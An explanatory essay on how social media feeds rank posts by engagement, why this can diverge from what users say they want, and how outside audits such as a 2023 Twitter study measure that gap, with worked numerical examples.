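# The gap between engagement signals and stated user preferences in recommender systems, and transparency duties for platforms

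## What are engagement signals and stated preferences?

A recommender system is software that chooses which items a person sees, and in what order, from far more material than anyone could look through. On social media, it produces the feed, the stream of posts or videos a user sees when they open the app. Most large platforms order their feeds mainly by engagement-based ranking, which places a post higher the more likely the user is to engage with it. Engaging with a post means doing something the platform records and uses for ranking, such as clicking, liking, replying, reposting or watching for a while, and the records of these actions are called engagement signals.

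Platforms that rank this way infer what people want from what they do. A want inferred from behaviour is a revealed preference. A stated preference is what users say they want through a survey, a rating or a setting they change on purpose. The two can differ. For *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young Americans who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. They selected participants for this mismatch, so the interviews illustrate it but don't measure how common it is. The preference gap, or "the gap" for short, is the measured difference between what a ranking shows and what its users say they want.

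### How a feed gets its order

Meta's *Instagram Feed AI system*, a public description updated in June 2026, sets out the steps for ranking posts from accounts a user follows. The system gathers the available posts and removes any that break the rules. A lightweight model narrows the rest to about 700. Other models predict how the user will respond, and the system then scores about 500 posts and sorts them by score. Where the feed also draws on posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, the system filters out a much larger share. Meta (2023) described an Instagram Explore system that started from billions of items, narrowed them to thousands of candidates, and passed only the best 100 to its most computationally demanding model.

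That last model estimates, for each post, the probability that this particular user will click, like, tap "see less" and so on. It learns these probabilities from what users did with earlier posts. The system then multiplies each probability by a weight, a number that expresses how much the company values that action, and adds up the results:

score = sum over all actions of (weight of the action × predicted probability of the action)

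Unwelcome actions count against a post, so Meta subtracts the "see less" term. A final pass can rank potentially harmful posts lower or separate consecutive posts by one author.

In a made-up case with two actions, a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. Post A is a friend's photograph of a mended bicycle. Post B is a stranger's claim that cyclists should pay road tax.

| | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score | "Do you want to see this?" |
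|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post A | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 × 0.10 + 10 × 0.02 = 0.30 | Yes |
| Post B | 0.04 | 0.08 | 1 × 0.04 + 10 × 0.08 = 0.84 | No |

Post B ranks first because this user may well stop to argue with it. The sum doesn't include the user's answer in the last column. The weights matter as much as the predictions. If a reply also had a weight of 1, the two posts would tie at 0.12, and any higher weight for replies would put B first.

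Companies set these weights largely by experiment. Meta's engineers choose a metric to improve, limit how far other metrics may fall, and run an automated search over possible settings, which can take more than a month. Real formulas are also longer than the example. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) lists ten kinds of predicted engagement in Twitter's ranking as of April 2023, including lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. According to *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024), the full algorithm often has hundreds of further terms, and most platforms give substantial weight to quality scores, which rate a post for things like spam or clickbait regardless of who is looking. YouTube may not have a single set of weights.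 Todd Beaupré, who runs growth and discovery there, said in an interview covered in PPC Land's *Subscribers skip 90% of uploads in their feed, YouTube director says* that the weighting differs between people and even for one person at different times. For example, time spent may matter more on a television, and a like more on a phone.

### From watching to writing

Signals differ in how much deliberation they take. The list below runs roughly from the most passive to the most deliberate.

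| Signal | What the user does | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Watch time | Lets a video run | Whether they enjoyed it or were waiting for a payoff that never came |
| Click | Opens an item | Whether it was what the title promised |
| Reply | Writes under a post | Whether they were pleased or furious |
| Like | Taps a button others can see | Which part of the post they liked, or whether they were being polite |
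| Follow | Subscribes to an account | Which of the account's posts they want |
| "Not interested" | Picks an option in a menu | What put them off |
| Survey answer | Responds to a question about a post | How far the wording shaped the answer |
| Written instruction | Types what they want more or less of | How faithfully the system carries it out |

YouTube has moved partway down this list. The company wrote in a 2021 blog post that its early system relied heavily on clicks, until staff noticed in 2011 that people searching for tennis highlights were clicking through one video after another of fans talking about the match. YouTube added watch time in 2012, and views immediately fell 20%. Watch time was also flawed, because people stay up late watching things they later regret, so the company turned to surveys.

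The exact line between engagement signals and stated preferences is hard to draw. Cunningham and colleagues class a like as engagement because other people can see it and, unlike a control, it does not directly change what the feed shows. They class follows, "see less" and blocking as controls. But in *Instagram Explore AI system*, Meta advises users to tap Like "to signal your interest in a post", in the same list as the "Not Interested" option. A user who follows that advice is stating a preference by tapping Like, while another user may do the same only to be polite.

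Users follow accounts deliberately, but a follow doesn't show which of an account's posts they want to see, and the ranking has to choose among posts. Beaupré told creators that even their best videos probably draw clicks from about 10% or less of the subscribers who see them in one part of the site. Milli and colleagues make a related point about the chronological baseline, the feed of newest posts from followed accounts that researchers compare with a ranked feed. This baseline follows the user's choice of accounts but doesn't account for the user wanting only some of their posts.

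Even a survey answer may not reflect what a user wants. Researchers at Meta have tested a question about how likely users are to come back to the app for similar posts, which asks them to predict their behaviour. Someone trying to cut down on an app could truthfully answer "very likely" while wishing they used it less. The clearest stated preferences are answers to questions about what users want to see, and settings users change to get it.

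### Why platforms rank on behaviour

Behavioural data is plentiful and easy to collect. *BPR* (2012), a technical paper on learning rankings from clicks and purchases, notes that a system can track such feedback automatically because users do not have to state their tastes. Survey answers are scarce by comparison. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Chinese video company Kuaishou attaches a one-tap questionnaire to about 0.5% of video views, and that users click on fewer than 2% of those questionnaires. That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views.

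The few users who answer surveys are also unrepresentative. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, found that some TikTok users are much more likely than others to fill in a survey. To correct for this, they estimate each user's chance of responding and weight the answer by its inverse, so an answer from someone who responds one time in fifty counts fifty times. This helps only to the extent that the estimates are accurate, and it still leaves out people who never answer.

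The other reason is commercial. Cunningham and colleagues found strong evidence that ranking by predicted engagement keeps people coming back. Several platforms have kept some users on a roughly chronological feed for months or years, and those users spend less time on the platform and return less often than users on the ordinary feed. On Twitter they saw about 38% fewer posts a day. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of engagement-based ranking, because the ordinary feed also includes quality scores and much else. It also doesn't settle what people prefer, since time spent is itself a behaviour.

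Some survey answers add little to predictions of whether users will return. *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper from Meta by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, used between 58,000 and 77,000 answers to each of three questions across 18 countries to predict whether each user would come back the next day. Predictions from behaviour and background data alone were right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer to "Was this video worth your time?" left the figure at 78%, and adding their answer about how well the video matched their interests made no significant difference either. Adding the answer to the "likely to return" question raised it to 83%. Answers to that question also overlapped little with any engagement signal, so they provided information that clicks and likes did not.

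The study suggests that a company will find it easy to adopt stated preferences that improve the forecast it cares about. Asking users about returning improved that forecast, but asking whether their time was well spent, which is closer to what a critic of the feed would ask, did not. However, the study looks only one day ahead, and the benefits of worthwhile videos might emerge over a year.

### Surveys inside the ranking

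Platforms do use surveys, and more openly than they once did. Cunningham and colleagues based their paper on a workshop of 18 people from seven platforms, three universities and an institute. Five of the seven platforms were already using item-level surveys, which ask users about a specific post. Because answers are so rare, platforms usually train a model on the ones they receive to predict what every user would say about every candidate post. YouTube did this with star ratings, counting only videos that users gave four or five stars as "valued watchtime", and held back some answers to check the predictions. One workshop platform put the typical correlation between predicted and actual answers at around 0.2, which means the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers. That is poor for any single post, but the predictions may still shift averages over millions of views.

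The ranking then adds the predicted answer as one more term in its sum. Yu and colleagues give TikTok's formula, which adds the predicted survey response, multiplied by a weight, to the scores for likes, follows and the rest. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, a paper from Google, describes a large industrial system that also combines satisfaction predictions with engagement predictions.

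The survey term's effect on the ranking depends on its weight. Suppose the model in the earlier example predicts a 0.7 chance of a "yes, show me this" for post A and a 0.2 chance for post B. If the survey term has a weight of 0.5, B still ranks higher, with a score of 0.94 to A's 0.65. At a weight of 2, A ranks higher, with 1.70 to B's 1.24. A company can therefore say truthfully that surveys feed into its ranking even if they hardly change the order of posts.

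Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) is the fullest recent company account of this gap. Facebook asks randomly chosen viewers to rate, from one to five, how well the video they have just watched matches their interests. Measured against these ratings, Meta's older rules for inferring interest had a precision of 48.3%, meaning that users agreed with fewer than half of the matches the rules identified. A model trained on the survey raised precision to 63.2%. Facebook now gives videos with a high predicted match what Meta calls a "modest boost" and moves those with a low one down. In a test on more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84%, and total engagement rose by 5.2%.

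So a platform can serve stated preferences without losing engagement, at least for a change of this size. Two things weaken the result as evidence about the gap. Companies have a strong incentive to publish changes that improved both measures and not those that improved one but worsened the other. The survey model also takes the main system's engagement predictions as input, so its estimate of what people would say is partly based on their behavior.

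Kim and colleagues note that asking about posts one at a time also has limits, since nobody can rate everything they see and an answer about one post is hard to extend to others. Newer features let users describe what they want in words. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (February 2026) announced a way to tell the Threads feed which topics to show more or less of for a while. YouTube is testing a custom feed built from a typed prompt, available only in English and in the United States. Participants in the 2024 workshop had foreseen such tools and doubted that many people would write full sentences to them. On most platforms, at most a few percent of users use any ranking control other than the follow button.

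### What an audit is, and why disclosure might follow

Outsiders see little of this arithmetic, even on X (formerly Twitter), which has published code. An audit is a systematic test of what a recommender system shows to whom, usually by people outside the company. For an audit in February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and also gathered the ten newest tweets from the accounts that user followed. Participants went through both sets, shuffled together, and said whether they wanted to see more tweets like each one. Comparing the answers for the two sets measures how well the ranking serves stated preferences. Comparing the content measures amplification, which is how much more often the ranking shows a kind of content than the chronological baseline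 does.

The argument for a duty to disclose starts from the fact that platforms hold the relevant data. A platform that predicts survey answers already has estimates of engagement and stated preference for the same posts, and could work out how often they disagree. Meta's Reels announcement gives the change in high ratings but not the share of videos that received them before or after, so readers cannot tell how much mismatch remains. In its description of Instagram, Meta tells users that the feed predicts what they will find "most valuable and relevant", and lists the predictions without their weights. If an audit finds that people do not want much of what they are shown, that finding bears on the company's own description of its product. The company could measure the mismatch better than any outsider, and users cannot check it for themselves.

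Any such duty would have to specify the survey question as well as the number to be reported, because a platform that chose its own wording could report a very small gap. Participants in the 2024 workshop said that it is hard to get answers other than four or five on a five-point scale, and that "worth your time" is a low bar.

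## Why do behaviour and stated wishes differ, and which should count?

The preference gap probably exists partly because platforms earn money from attention and so have little reason to show people what they say they want, but it can also arise without a profit motive. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) describes a platform that cares only about its users' happiness and can still make them worse off, because it sees what they do and has to guess what they value. The paper compares the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has nearly finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may have loved the chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take them away.

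### The two-selves model

The model splits a user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post or video, the impulsive self responds first. If the item appealed to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to leave. Otherwise the reflective self decides whether to continue. The reflective self also decides whether to open the app, taking into account how long the impulsive self is likely to keep scrolling.

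Four quantities determine how a session turns out:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while that self is still interested.
- q, the "span", is the chance after each item that the reflective self wants another.
- p, the "moreishness", is the chance that an item pulls the impulsive self on to the next one.
- W is the value of whatever the user would otherwise do in the time one item takes.

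A session has two stages. While the reflective self is interested, the user sees 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each. After that the reflective self has had enough, but the user can't leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This stage lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Adding the stages gives:

items seen = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

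If the net value would be negative, the reflective self doesn't open the app, and both figures are zero.

In an invented case, an item is worth 1.5 to the user, the alternative is worth 1, and q is 0.9. The table shows what happens as the platform picks more moreish posts and changes nothing else.

| Moreishness (p) | Items seen per session | Net value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 4 |
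| 0.75 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.83 | 15 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

Engineers who looked only at session length would see it rise steadily from 10 items to 15, and then see the user abruptly quit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this happens whenever a platform changes only moreishness. Each increase lengthens the session, so engagement peaks when the user is about to give up. At that point the net value to the user is exactly zero, the same as if they had never opened the app.

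Longer sessions can also be good for the user, but the platform can't tell from session length alone whether they are. Suppose the platform had instead found posts that hold the reflective self's interest for longer, raising q from 0.9 to about 0.923 with no moreishness. Sessions would again rise to 13 items, but the user's net value would be 6.5 instead of 2.

Moreish posts aren't always bad for the user. If the value of an item in this example rises by 0.4 times p, the user's net value peaks at 6 when p is 0.5, compared with 5 for posts with no pull. But engagement keeps growing until p is about 0.9, where net value has fallen to zero.

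In the model, a gap can also arise without impulsive behaviour, because engagement can favour posts that take longer to give users what they came for, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would do. Engagement is a good guide to value when no posts are very moreish and all are worth roughly the same. Finding out how far real feeds meet those conditions requires evidence from outside the model.

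Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the user's actual ones, so their model can't be used to settle which self should count. Anyone who doubts that assumption can accept all the mathematics and still think the scrolling user knows best.

### A gap without a divided user

*The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) describes a similar problem but starts from the opposite assumption. In its model, users always choose the most valuable item on offer, so nobody acts against their own wishes. Items are either popular, with a fixed base value, or niche, with a value that varies.

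A made-up example shows how engagement can fail to reflect what users value. A popular video is worth 5 to everyone, and a niche video about lock-picking is worth 20 to one user in ten and nothing to the rest. If the feed offers two popular videos, everyone watches one and the average value is 5. If it offers one of each, everyone still watches one video, but the lock-picking enthusiasts get 20, and the average rises to 6.5. The platform records the same number of views in both cases.

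This kind of gap needs a different remedy. Break reminders and time limits might help someone who can't stop scrolling, but they do nothing for an enthusiast who never sees the video they would have loved. Auditors usually ask people whether they want more posts like the ones in front of them. That would also miss much of this loss, since the users in the example are reasonably happy with what they watched.

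### Engagement as a measurement of value

If engagement is an unreliable guide, one response is to interpret it more carefully. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) treats value much as psychologists treat intelligence, as something researchers can't observe directly and have to infer from imperfect measurements. The ranking objective is then the probability that a user values a post, given everything they did with it.

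The method can link behaviour to value only if the designer assumes what at least one signal means. Milli, Belli and Hardt, working with Twitter, chose its "See less often" button and assumed that users who tap it almost certainly don't value the tweet. They then used data from millions of users to estimate that a retweet is stronger evidence of value than a reply, and a reply stronger evidence than a click. Designers can also use the method to interpret combinations of actions, which they can't do with a simple weighted sum.

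Besides using the button, the designer has to assume what share of posts users value, both in a random selection and in the algorithm's selection. Suppose users click on 5% of random posts and 8% of the algorithm's. If the designer assumes that users value 30% of the random posts and 60% of the algorithm's, then users must click on 12% of the posts they value and 2% of the rest. For a post with a 50% chance of being valued, a click raises that chance to 86%. If the designer assumes 20% and 80% instead, the same click rates mean that a click raises it to only 69%.

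Milli, Belli and Hardt call this step a heuristic for a rough estimate. It generally relies on the assumption that the algorithm's choices are worth more to users than random ones, which is close to what an outside auditor would want to test. They accept that they can't tell from engagement figures whether the method has worked, so they check whether its results make sense as a measure of value. The designer has to define "value", and choosing a different button would change the definition.

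In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) look at another behaviour, return visits. In their model, each visit makes further visits more likely, partly through impulse, which fades quickly, and partly through the value the user got, which fades slowly. With the rates they used in most of their simulations, about 2% of the impulsive effect is left after one unit of time, compared with 37% of the effect of value. They prove that a platform with enough data on visits can tell the two effects apart under certain conditions, one of which is that the effects fade at different speeds.

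In their simulations, ranking by this estimate of value achieved the highest value possible. Ranking by engagement achieved about half that, even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. But Agarwal and colleagues, who work at Meta, tested the method only on data generated by their own model, so the result shows that it works if people behave as the model assumes. When the two effects faded equally fast, the method could not separate them. The model also leaves out long-term addiction, and the researchers concede that users may keep returning while their goals go unmet, so someone who opens an app every day out of habit would appear satisfied.

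Both methods get more information from behaviour than counting clicks does, but each depends on an assumption about what valuable use looks like. Checking that assumption requires evidence other than the behaviour itself, and the obvious way to get it is to ask users.

### From "I don't want this" to "the ranking fails me"

Critics of engagement-based ranking often move straight from users' answers to the conclusion that the ranking fails them. That step needs four premises:

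1. The answers report what users want.
2. Answers about single posts add up to a verdict on the feed.
3. What people want on reflection counts for more than what they do.
4. Another ranking could have served those wishes better.

People might give answers that reflect who they would like to be, or how they would like a researcher to see them. Someone who asks for science news but keeps reading celebrity gossip may sincerely wish to change, and that wish is a real preference. They may also have no such wish and have asked only to look respectable.

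In *Behaviorism is Not Enough*, Ekstrand and Willemsen (2016) offer two explanations for why a user's behaviour might differ from their stated wishes. The user may not understand their own desires, in which case recommendations based on their behaviour will be good. Or they may be unhappy with their behaviour, and those recommendations will reinforce a habit they want to break. A platform can't tell which explanation is right from a single survey answer.

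Kim and colleagues tried to reduce the pressure to look good. They avoided labels such as "divisive" and gave each participant ten coins to divide among eight posts, according to how much similar content they would like in an ideal feed. Each coin given to one post left one fewer for the others. In later interviews, participants built a feed for an invented person. Their coin choices were closer to these feeds than to one ranked by engagement, which is some evidence that the choices reflected stable preferences. But both tasks invited careful reflection, so the similarity could also come from participants wanting to seem thoughtful in both.

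People can also be sincere about what they want and still misjudge whether a particular post provides it. In the interviews, two of the 20 participants wanted to build trustworthy, educational feeds but knew too little about the news outlets to recognise reliable ones, and they ended up with feeds much like the engagement-ranked one.

Actions can help to separate sincere wishes from polite ones. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest watching how many users voluntarily add break reminders to their feeds. If the number grows while the platform is optimising for engagement, the extra engagement is probably bad for users. Switching on a reminder and leaving it on is better evidence of what someone wants than a survey answer. Not using such controls is weaker evidence that people don't want them. Few people use them, but one of Kim and colleagues' participants pointed out that platforms often hide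 them in settings.

#### Does the wording create the wish?

Answers can also depend on how someone asks. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026) tested this by having participants specify a baseline feed, construct a second version and compare the two, to see whether drawing out their wishes differently led to posts they preferred. Some wishes may become clear only as people talk them through. Ekstrand and Willemsen note that users might not know what they want but can respond to ideas. Wishes can also shift from day to day. One of Kim and colleagues' participants said that people might feel liberal on some days and "something else" on others.

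An audit can reduce the effect of survey bias by asking the same question about posts from two rankings. If the wording makes people too generous, it should inflate both sets of answers, and the difference between them will remain. The comparison does not remove all bias, because the bias may depend on the post. People who want to look good probably lower their ratings of crude political insults more than their ratings of cooking videos. A ranking that shows more insults would then look worse than it is.

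#### Ten good posts can make a bad feed

Someone may be glad to see any one of ten videos about sourdough but not want all ten in a row. Ratings of single posts miss this and other preferences about the mix of posts. Kim and colleagues found that participants thought about the feed as a whole. One participant placed Fox News and CNN side by side so that the reader wouldn't get a constant stream of one kind of content.

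Recent experiments therefore also ask about whole feeds. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* asked people to rate the top twenty posts in each of two feeds and to say which feed they preferred. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) surveyed people about their values, turned the answers into ranking weights, and showed the resulting feed beside Twitter's engagement ranking. It also tested whether people notice such changes by showing 141 participants pairs of feeds and asking which one had been ranked by a particular value.

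These designs answer the objection better than post ratings do, but they have a limitation too. The value study took its posts from users' existing "For You" timelines, so it could reorder what engagement-based ranking had already selected but couldn't show people what that ranking had left out, such as the lock-picking video.

Post ratings are still useful for identifying poor feeds. If a user wants to see hardly any of the posts in a feed, rearranging them won't help much. Low ratings are more informative than high ones, because a feed of highly rated posts may still be repetitive or lopsided.

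#### What if people like being provoked?

Not every post that annoys someone should be counted as unwanted. Some people enjoy an argument, and others put up with irritating posts for a reason. One of Kim and colleagues' participants disliked content "trying to say you're wrong" but included it so that the invented reader could see both sides.

Asking people whether they want something avoids that mistake, since anyone who values provocation can say yes, but asking about their mood doesn't. The objection still has some force for people who enjoy a fight and won't admit it, though the problem there is again that their answers aren't honest. Engagement has the opposite weakness. Ekstrand and Willemsen mention "hate-reads", which people open because they dislike them, and a click on a hate-read looks the same as a click on a welcome challenge.

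#### Nobody has to stay

Defenders of behavioural evidence can reply that stating a wish commits people to nothing, and that people who disliked their feeds would leave. In the two-selves model, people who stay do gain something, because the reflective self leaves once a visit is worth less than the alternative. But the user in the numerical example stays whether the net value is 5 or 2, so staying shows that the app is better than nothing, not that its ranking is better than another ranking.

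Users also decide whether to stay on a platform based on the whole service, not just the feed. A parent may put up with a poor feed because the school's football club announces its fixtures there. Ekstrand and Willemsen warn that a lack of meaningful alternatives may drive behaviour. They also repeat an example Neil Hunt of Netflix gave at a 2014 conference, in which the company's key measure, whether people watched films, didn't distinguish users who valued the service from those who were addicted to it. Kleinberg and colleagues add that people whom experimenters induce not to use social media don't appear less happy, and some appear happier.

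The long-running comparisons with roughly chronological feeds are better evidence for the platforms, because they compare one ranking with another. People on the chronological feeds come back less often. In the two-selves model, the reflective self decides whether to open the app, so fewer visits suggest a less valuable feed. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, return visits are weaker evidence of value, because a steady supply of moreish posts can keep renewing a short-lived urge to return. Neither model accounts for habit. The comparisons still give critics reason to hesitate before claiming that engagement-based ranking gives people nothing they want.

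#### Is the reflective self always right?

A nurse who says in a survey that she wants more foreign news may come home from a night shift and watch a video about furniture restoration instead. She might be failing to live up to her values, or she might be choosing sensibly, and her survey answer might express little more than guilt. Stated wishes can mislead too, because people answering a questionnaire don't always know what they will need later in the day.

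However, users' responses to recommendations can't settle whether behaviour should count for more, because the dispute is about whether response is the right test. Ekstrand and Willemsen quote Amatriain, an engineer with experience at Netflix, who found behavioural signals "almost always" better than explicit ones, but in this debate "better" often means that users respond more. Ekstrand and Willemsen want to keep behavioural data and find the cases where it isn't the better guide, such as when someone is trying to eat better or wants a less stressful feed.

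A more promising approach is to word questions so that users can choose rest without apology. For example, a platform could ask a nurse what she wants from her feed after work. If she still says she wants less of what she is getting, the platform has little reason to claim that it knows what she wants better than she does.

#### Could another ranking have done better?

Even when a user sincerely says, after careful thought, that they didn't want a post, the ranking may not be at fault. If a user's friends posted forty times today and only four posts were any good, at least six of the first ten posts will be unwanted in any order. The share of unwanted posts is therefore weak evidence about the algorithm. It is more informative to compare that share with the share under a specified alternative, usually a chronological feed. Doing better than the chronological feed is a modest achievement,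 but doing worse is a real failure because the platform could have sorted the same accounts' posts by time.

Stated preferences are therefore a reasonable benchmark for comparing rankings, provided the question suits the purpose and the posts come from the same user's accounts. They are much weaker as an absolute score for a single feed.

### Three standards for a feed

Arguments about feeds often go wrong because people apply different standards without noticing. They may judge a feed by what the user wants on reflection, what is good for the user, or what is good for society. Kim and colleagues cite a similar distinction by Iason Gabriel, who writes on ethics and AI, between what people would desire if they were rational and informed, what is best for them, and what is morally right.

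| Standard | What a gap can show | What else an audit would need |
|---|---|---|
| What the user wants on reflection | That a ranking serves these wishes worse than a named alternative does | A well-chosen question and a fair comparison |
| What is good for the user | A reason to look for harm | Measures of outcomes such as sleep, mood or regret |
| What is good for society | Very little by itself | Measures of the posts and their effects, such as accuracy or hostility |

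A feed can follow a user's stated wishes and still harm the user. For example, a man who has put his savings into one cryptocurrency may decide, after some thought, that he wants to see only posts that encourage him to hold on. A feed that shows him only those posts has no preference gap, but it may contribute to his financial ruin.

Regret reflects the user's own good more closely than a post rating does. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that a platform could ask people how long they want to spend on it and compare the answer with how long they actually spend. In the numerical example with p at 0.75, the user wants 10 items but sees 13, and the three extra items are a sign of moreishness. Kleinberg and colleagues warn against simply minimising regretted time, because a person who never opens the app has none. A moderately moreish feed may also be worth some regret.

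A feed can also give its user what they want and still be bad for other people. Suppose a town is arguing about a bypass. Each resident decides, on reflection, to see only posts from their own side, and the platform complies. People like what they read and stop scrolling when they mean to. But when the council holds its public meeting, half the people there have never seen the argument about lorries outside the primary school, and the other half have never heard from the farmer whose land the road would cross, so the town makes a worse decision.

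When the February 2023 Twitter audit re-ranked tweets by users' own answers, the new feeds contained fewer posts from political opponents. In Kim and colleagues' study, however, the feeds that participants built mixed political viewpoints about as much as the engagement-ranked feed did. The difference may lie in what each study asked. The Twitter users said what they wanted to see for themselves, while Kim and colleagues' participants decided what an invented person ought to see. Many of those participants talked about balance, accuracy and avoiding posts that stir up hatred. Those are partly judgements about what is good for other people, so the study can't show that its participants would choose such feeds for themselves. It also can't show how common such judgements are, because it had only 20 participants and used 15 posts that the researchers had picked for their variety.

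Content that widens the preference gap can still benefit society. During a flood, a platform might show residents a correction to a false rumour about the water supply, and many who believed the rumour might say they don't want more such corrections. Showing the correction would widen the gap, and removing it would make the feed look better by users' ratings.

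## How does an audit measure the gap?

The February 2023 Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues is a good model for measuring the preference gap because the researchers captured each person's ranked feed and chronological baseline at the same moment.

### Collecting the ratings

1. Choose the users. Milli and colleagues recruited adults in the United States who used Twitter at least a few times a week, followed at least 50 accounts and browsed with Chrome.
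2. Capture the ranked feed. A browser extension loaded each participant's home page and saved the top tweets. It covered the page while it worked, so nobody could read the tweets before rating them.
3. Capture the baseline. The researchers collected each participant's chronological feed at the same time. A baseline collected an hour later would have covered different news.
4. Collect ratings with the source hidden. The tweets appeared in random order, and participants answered "yes", "indifferent" or "no" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.
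5. Compare the answers for the two feeds.

The random order matters because a post's position affects how people respond to it. *The Ranking Effect* (2025) found that on Reddit's r/popular feed, the odds of someone selecting a post were about 40% lower in the bottom half than at the top. People also get tired, so if they rated one whole feed before the other, they might rate the second less carefully.

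An audit can't perfectly hide which feed a tweet came from, because a participant who sees a tweet from an account they don't follow may guess that the ranking chose it. In the Twitter audit, that guess would often have been wrong, since such tweets made up 31% of the chronological feeds, compared with 43% of the ranked feeds. They probably reached the chronological feeds through reposts.

Participants in the Twitter audit installed a browser extension for $10, and they weren't typical users. 53% were under 35, compared with 33% of the Twitter users in a 2020 national election survey. People signed up 2,504 times, but the researchers could use only 1,730 responses, because data collection failed for some participants and others didn't finish or failed attention checks. The comparison between feeds is still fair for those who remained, but other users might have answered differently.

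### Turning ratings into an estimate

The usual estimate scores "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and then calculates:

gap = (mean rating in the ranked feed − mean rating in the baseline) ÷ SD of the baseline ratings

A negative result means the ranking serves stated preferences worse than the baseline does. In a made-up example, one user rates ten posts from each feed, and no post appears in both.

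| | Yes | Indifferent | No | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranked feed | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Chronological feed | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0.4 |

The difference between the means is −0.2. The variance of the chronological ratings is the average squared score minus the square of the mean, or 0.6 − 0.16 = 0.44. The SD is the square root of the variance, 0.66, so the gap is −0.2 ÷ 0.66, or −0.30 SD.

The ranked feed has two unwanted posts where the chronological feed has two that the user doesn't mind either way. Both feeds have five wanted posts, so an auditor who counted only "yes" answers would find no gap. An auditor who thought an unwanted post does twice as much harm as a wanted post does good would score "no" as −2, and the raw difference would double to −0.4. Auditors can't tell from the data which scale is right, so they should publish the share of each answer as well as the average to let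 readers apply their own scale.

Milli and colleagues allowed people to take part up to four times. For each person, they averaged the ratings for each feed and subtracted one average from the other. They then averaged these differences across people, so everyone counted equally regardless of how many times they took part.

They also divided by the SD of participants' averages, whereas the example above uses the SD of single ratings. Averages vary less than single ratings. In the Twitter audit's chronological feeds, the SD was about 0.36 for participants' averages and about 0.72 for single ratings, so dividing by the SD of averages makes the same raw difference look about twice as large. Two audits that both report "0.1 SD" may therefore have found quite different gaps.

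### Compared with what?

*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of algorithm audits, advises auditors to choose a baseline that convincingly answers "compared to what?" The choice of baseline can change the size of a gap and even its direction. The table compares the example's ranked feed, which has a mean of 0.2, with three baselines. The figure for random posts is invented.

| Baseline | Mean rating | Ranked feed minus baseline |
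|---|---|---|
| Ten posts drawn at random from the whole platform | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| The ten newest posts from followed accounts | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| The best-rated ten of all twenty posts | 1.0 | −0.8 |

A platform could report the top row and a critic the bottom one, and both would describe the same feed accurately. Comparing the feed with random posts shows whether the ranking reflects the user's preferences at all. The chronological comparison shows whether the ranking improves on sorting by time, and the comparison with the best ten available posts shows how much better the user could have done.

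A chronological baseline favours accounts that post often, as Bouchaud's simulation study *Auditing the audits* points out. A news agency that posts every few minutes can crowd out a cousin's monthly post, and a ranking could beat such a feed just by limiting how many posts it shows from each account. Ranking also affects the baseline over time, because users follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed and authors learn to write posts that rank well. If both feeds get worse together, the difference between them may not change.

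The best-ten baseline has a different problem, which is that noise in the ratings inflates it. Suppose a user answers by tossing a coin, "yes" for heads and "no" for tails. No ranking could average better than zero for this user. But if an auditor picks the ten best-rated posts out of twenty, their scores will average about 0.82, because the auditor has picked the posts where the coin landed heads. If the user rated them again, the average would fall back to around zero. Real answers are less noisy than this, but some of the −0.8 in the example probably comes from the same effect, which statisticians call the winner's curse.

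An auditor can correct for this by choosing posts with one set of answers and scoring them with another, for example by asking the same person again a week later. Even then, the best ten of twenty posts wouldn't be the best a platform could do. Milli and colleagues, who built a feed this way to see what it would contain, warn that they had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, while the platform has a much larger pool. The small pool makes the achievable improvement look too small. Noise makes it look too big when the same answers are used to choose and score posts, but an auditor can't assume that the two errors cancel out.

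### What each design can identify

Paired feeds are one of several ways to study a ranking, and most of the others can't measure the gap without an extra step.

| Design | What it can identify | What it can't identify |
|---|---|---|
| Paired feeds captured by a browser extension | Whether the same people prefer one feed's posts at one moment | Effects that build up over weeks |
| Donated data | What real users saw and did over months | What they wanted, or what another ranking would have shown them |
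| Automated test accounts | How a feed responds to a change in behaviour or profile | Anyone's preferences |
| Mock feeds | How people choose among posts the researcher controls | How often a real feed offers such choices |
| Simulation | How far a result depends on the auditor's own decisions | What a real platform's ranking does |
| Random insertion of posts | How users respond to posts the ranking didn't choose | What they wanted, unless someone also asks |
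| Randomised experiment | What a change of ranking does to people over time | Which posts were responsible |

The designs also differ in what platforms and the law allow, and in whether they work on phones.

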